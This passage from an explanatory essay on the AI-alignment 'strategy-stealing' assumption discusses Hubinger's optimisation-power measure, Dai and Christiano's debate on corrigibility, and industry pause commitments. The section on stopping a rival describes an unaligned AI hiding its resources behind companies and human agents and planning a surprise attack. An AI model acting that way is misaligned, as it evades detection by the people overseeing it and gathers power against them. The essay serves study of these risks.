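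This calculation is too pessimistic because it assumes independence. If training on short periods fails to produce competent planning over long ones, it will probably fail for most goals at once. In Liu and colleagues' orbit experiments, small errors accumulated quickly when a network built on its own predictions. A system whose judgement deteriorated in a similar way might behave strangely without competing effectively.

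Christiano expected some kind of transfer anyway. A model has to do something when it meets conditions unlike its training, and one with the knowledge and ability to plan will probably use them somehow. Developers also train many models and keep the ones that work. A tendency found in only a few models could spread if it made them more useful.

This condition depends more than the other two on what developers choose to do. A system that has the relevant knowledge but works only on short tasks would not meet it. Christiano treated two questions as separate discussions: whether anyone would build a dangerous planner, deliberately or by accident, and how much harm it would do.

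### Systems that serve some goals better than others

Competition could also cause harm through an AI system that faithfully tries to do what its owner asks. In *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing* (2020), Evan Hubinger considered a system that obeys Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google. Pichai presumably wants the company to make money, but also wants his family to be safe and the world to be in good condition. If the system is much better at making money than at improving the world, he might give it a lot of power to raise profits without realising how this will harm his other aims. Competition from companies with similar systems could also leave him little choice but to do so.

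Hubinger proposed a way to measure this imbalance. Let U be a goal, and imagine drawing policies at random from some base distribution and ranking them by how well they achieve U. A q-quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of this ranking. For an AI model M, let q* be the smallest fraction at which the quantilizer does at least as well as M. The model's optimisation power for U is then

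opt<sub>U</sub>(M) = −log<sub>2</sub> q*.

A model that does as well as a random pick from the best millionth of policies has about 20 bits of optimisation power, and one that matches the best thousandth has about 10. Hubinger calls a training procedure compatible with strategy-stealing if the optimisation power of the models it produces has a small standard deviation across the goals people might want to give them.

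A procedure that gives 20 bits for profit and 10 for the state of the world has a standard deviation of 5 over these two goals, while one that gives 12 bits for each has a standard deviation of zero. The comparison uses ranks because some goals are harder to achieve than others, but being in the top thousandth is equally impressive for an easy goal and a hard one.

Unlike Christiano's assumption, this criterion applies to a single system or training procedure, so it can describe a world with only one powerful system or one in which all the systems are alike. The choice of base distribution remains open. Hubinger suggested a distribution that gives simple policies more weight, and he agreed with a commenter that the score should also correct for how complicated the goal is to describe.

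The criterion would be hard to apply where it matters most, because calculating the second score requires ranking policies by how good they are for the world, and that ranking may itself be inaccessible. The balanced procedure in the example would also lose to the unbalanced one in a competition for profit. Compatibility with strategy-stealing would protect owners from an imbalance in their own systems, but it would not by itself protect them from rivals who accepted that imbalance.

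### Strategies that people cannot follow

Even with a well-balanced system, people might be unable to match a rival's strategy. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* distinguishes two ways this could happen. People might not think of the strategy, perhaps because the rival hides it, as hedge funds hide theirs from competitors. Or they might know the strategy but be unable to carry it out. For example, a person can understand that the Go program AlphaGo searches through many possible continuations, but cannot do that search unaided.

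People could overcome many failures of execution by giving the work to their own AI systems. Secrecy and complexity are harder to overcome. Dai's point that people may be unable to copy a strategy they do not understand also applies to an aligned AI acting on their behalf. He saw a basic tension between long-term success and corrigibility, which here means respecting what users currently want. Users make mistakes, and an assistant that goes along with those mistakes will do worse than a system that doesn't.

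Christiano answered that an aligned AI would use whatever procedure its rival had used to find its strategy, including everything the rival had learned about how to gain influence, rather than watch the rival and copy its actions. He also said that he had broad wishes in mind. Instead of telling the assistant to start a car company, a user might ask it to make money and ensure that the user stayed in control of the company and its profits.

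Dai objected that the two systems could not follow the same procedure, because only one of them has a definite goal of its own to plan toward. Christiano replied that the aligned system could look for resources useful for many purposes. The point of the assumption is that a good plan for a particular long-term goal can be turned into a good plan for gaining flexible influence.

Dai then asked what would happen if the user did not recognise the value of a resource such as a strategic location, a reputation, or a technology that takes many years to develop. Christiano thought users who understood the general argument would want their AI to gather whatever successful rivals were gathering.

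To show why this might not be enough, Dai described a person playing chess against a superhuman program. The person can see that the program is getting better positions but cannot get them just by deciding to want them. The only remedy is to hand every decision to another program that plays directly to win.

A chess player can safely hand a game over to an AI system because the rules state exactly what winning means. Handing over a company or a government is different, because the people doing so would need to know that the system was winning on their behalf. Christiano accepted a version of this point in 2020, saying that people have failed to build competitive aligned AI if unaligned systems can identify a resource as valuable and aligned ones cannot combine that knowledge with what their users want. The judgement of how good a situation really is may itself be inaccessible.

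A reviewer of his 2020 essay was more pessimistic. Methods such as debate and amplification replace what people want with a substitute, such as what would convince a human judge. An AI that wants paperclips can apply everything it knows directly to making them, while the supervised system has to reason through the substitute. The reviewer thought there was probably an inherent trade-off between safety and performance, so any method for bringing out inaccessible information would either reduce performance or create a new weakness for an attacker to exploit.

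The reviewer did not prove this, and even an inherent trade-off could be small. In the growth model, people using a method that reduced annual growth from 100 to 99 percent would remain ahead for nine centuries, but one that reduced it to 50 percent would not keep them ahead for long enough to rely on it. The claim would be much more informative with an estimate of how much growth must be lost.

### Stopping a rival without matching it

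People who hold most of the world's resources do not have to compete on a rival's terms. Christiano ended his 2019 post by observing that a majority can simply prevent a minority from doing something harmful. In the growth model, people could tax the AI's holdings at 25 percent a year without understanding how it had doubled its money. The tax would reduce its growth to 50 percent, the same as everyone else's, and its share would never rise above 1 percent.

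Prevention requires less information than imitation, but somebody would still have to know that the money belonged to the AI. An AI that controlled its resources through thousands of companies and human agents might not appear to own anything. People would then have the same difficulty as the owner of the bank account, who can read the statement but can't tell who is really in control.

The majority also has to discover a hostile group before it attacks. A group that plans to destroy its opponents in a single surprise attack has a strong reason to hide until it is ready. The majority could in principle launch the same kind of attack, but not against an opponent it does not know about. If attack is much easier than defence, a group with 1 percent of the world's resources could succeed.

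The reviewer who predicted a trade-off placed more hope in a period when people have deployed aligned superhuman systems and nobody has deployed dangerous unaligned ones, which would give people time to build defences. Rohin Shah, another commentator, agreed that people who had solved alignment, held 99 percent of resources and did not fight among themselves would probably keep their share. He was less sure how they would reach that position, since the scenarios that worried him involved people deploying AI without having solved alignment.

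Competition can put a company at a disadvantage if it alone is cautious. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The growth model illustrates this concern. If the side with 99 percent stood still for one year while the other side doubled, the smaller side's share would nearly double.

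In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to pace the development of the most advanced systems. According to ANI's report *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, he proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the call and promised that his company would match that commitment.

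The two positions are compatible, because a company that won't pause alone may still prefer that everyone slow down together. But Anthropic's and OpenAI's commitments concerned evaluators, and neither company can coordinate the industry's pace by itself. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied a few days later that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. A company that slowed down would still have to worry about competitors that did not.

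Any agreement to slow down would also need a way to detect violations. Evaluators inside a company could see how much computation it was using and which systems it was training, and could report any broken promises. They would find it much harder to determine what information those systems contained or what the systems could do with it, because inspecting a model does not make the information in it accessible.
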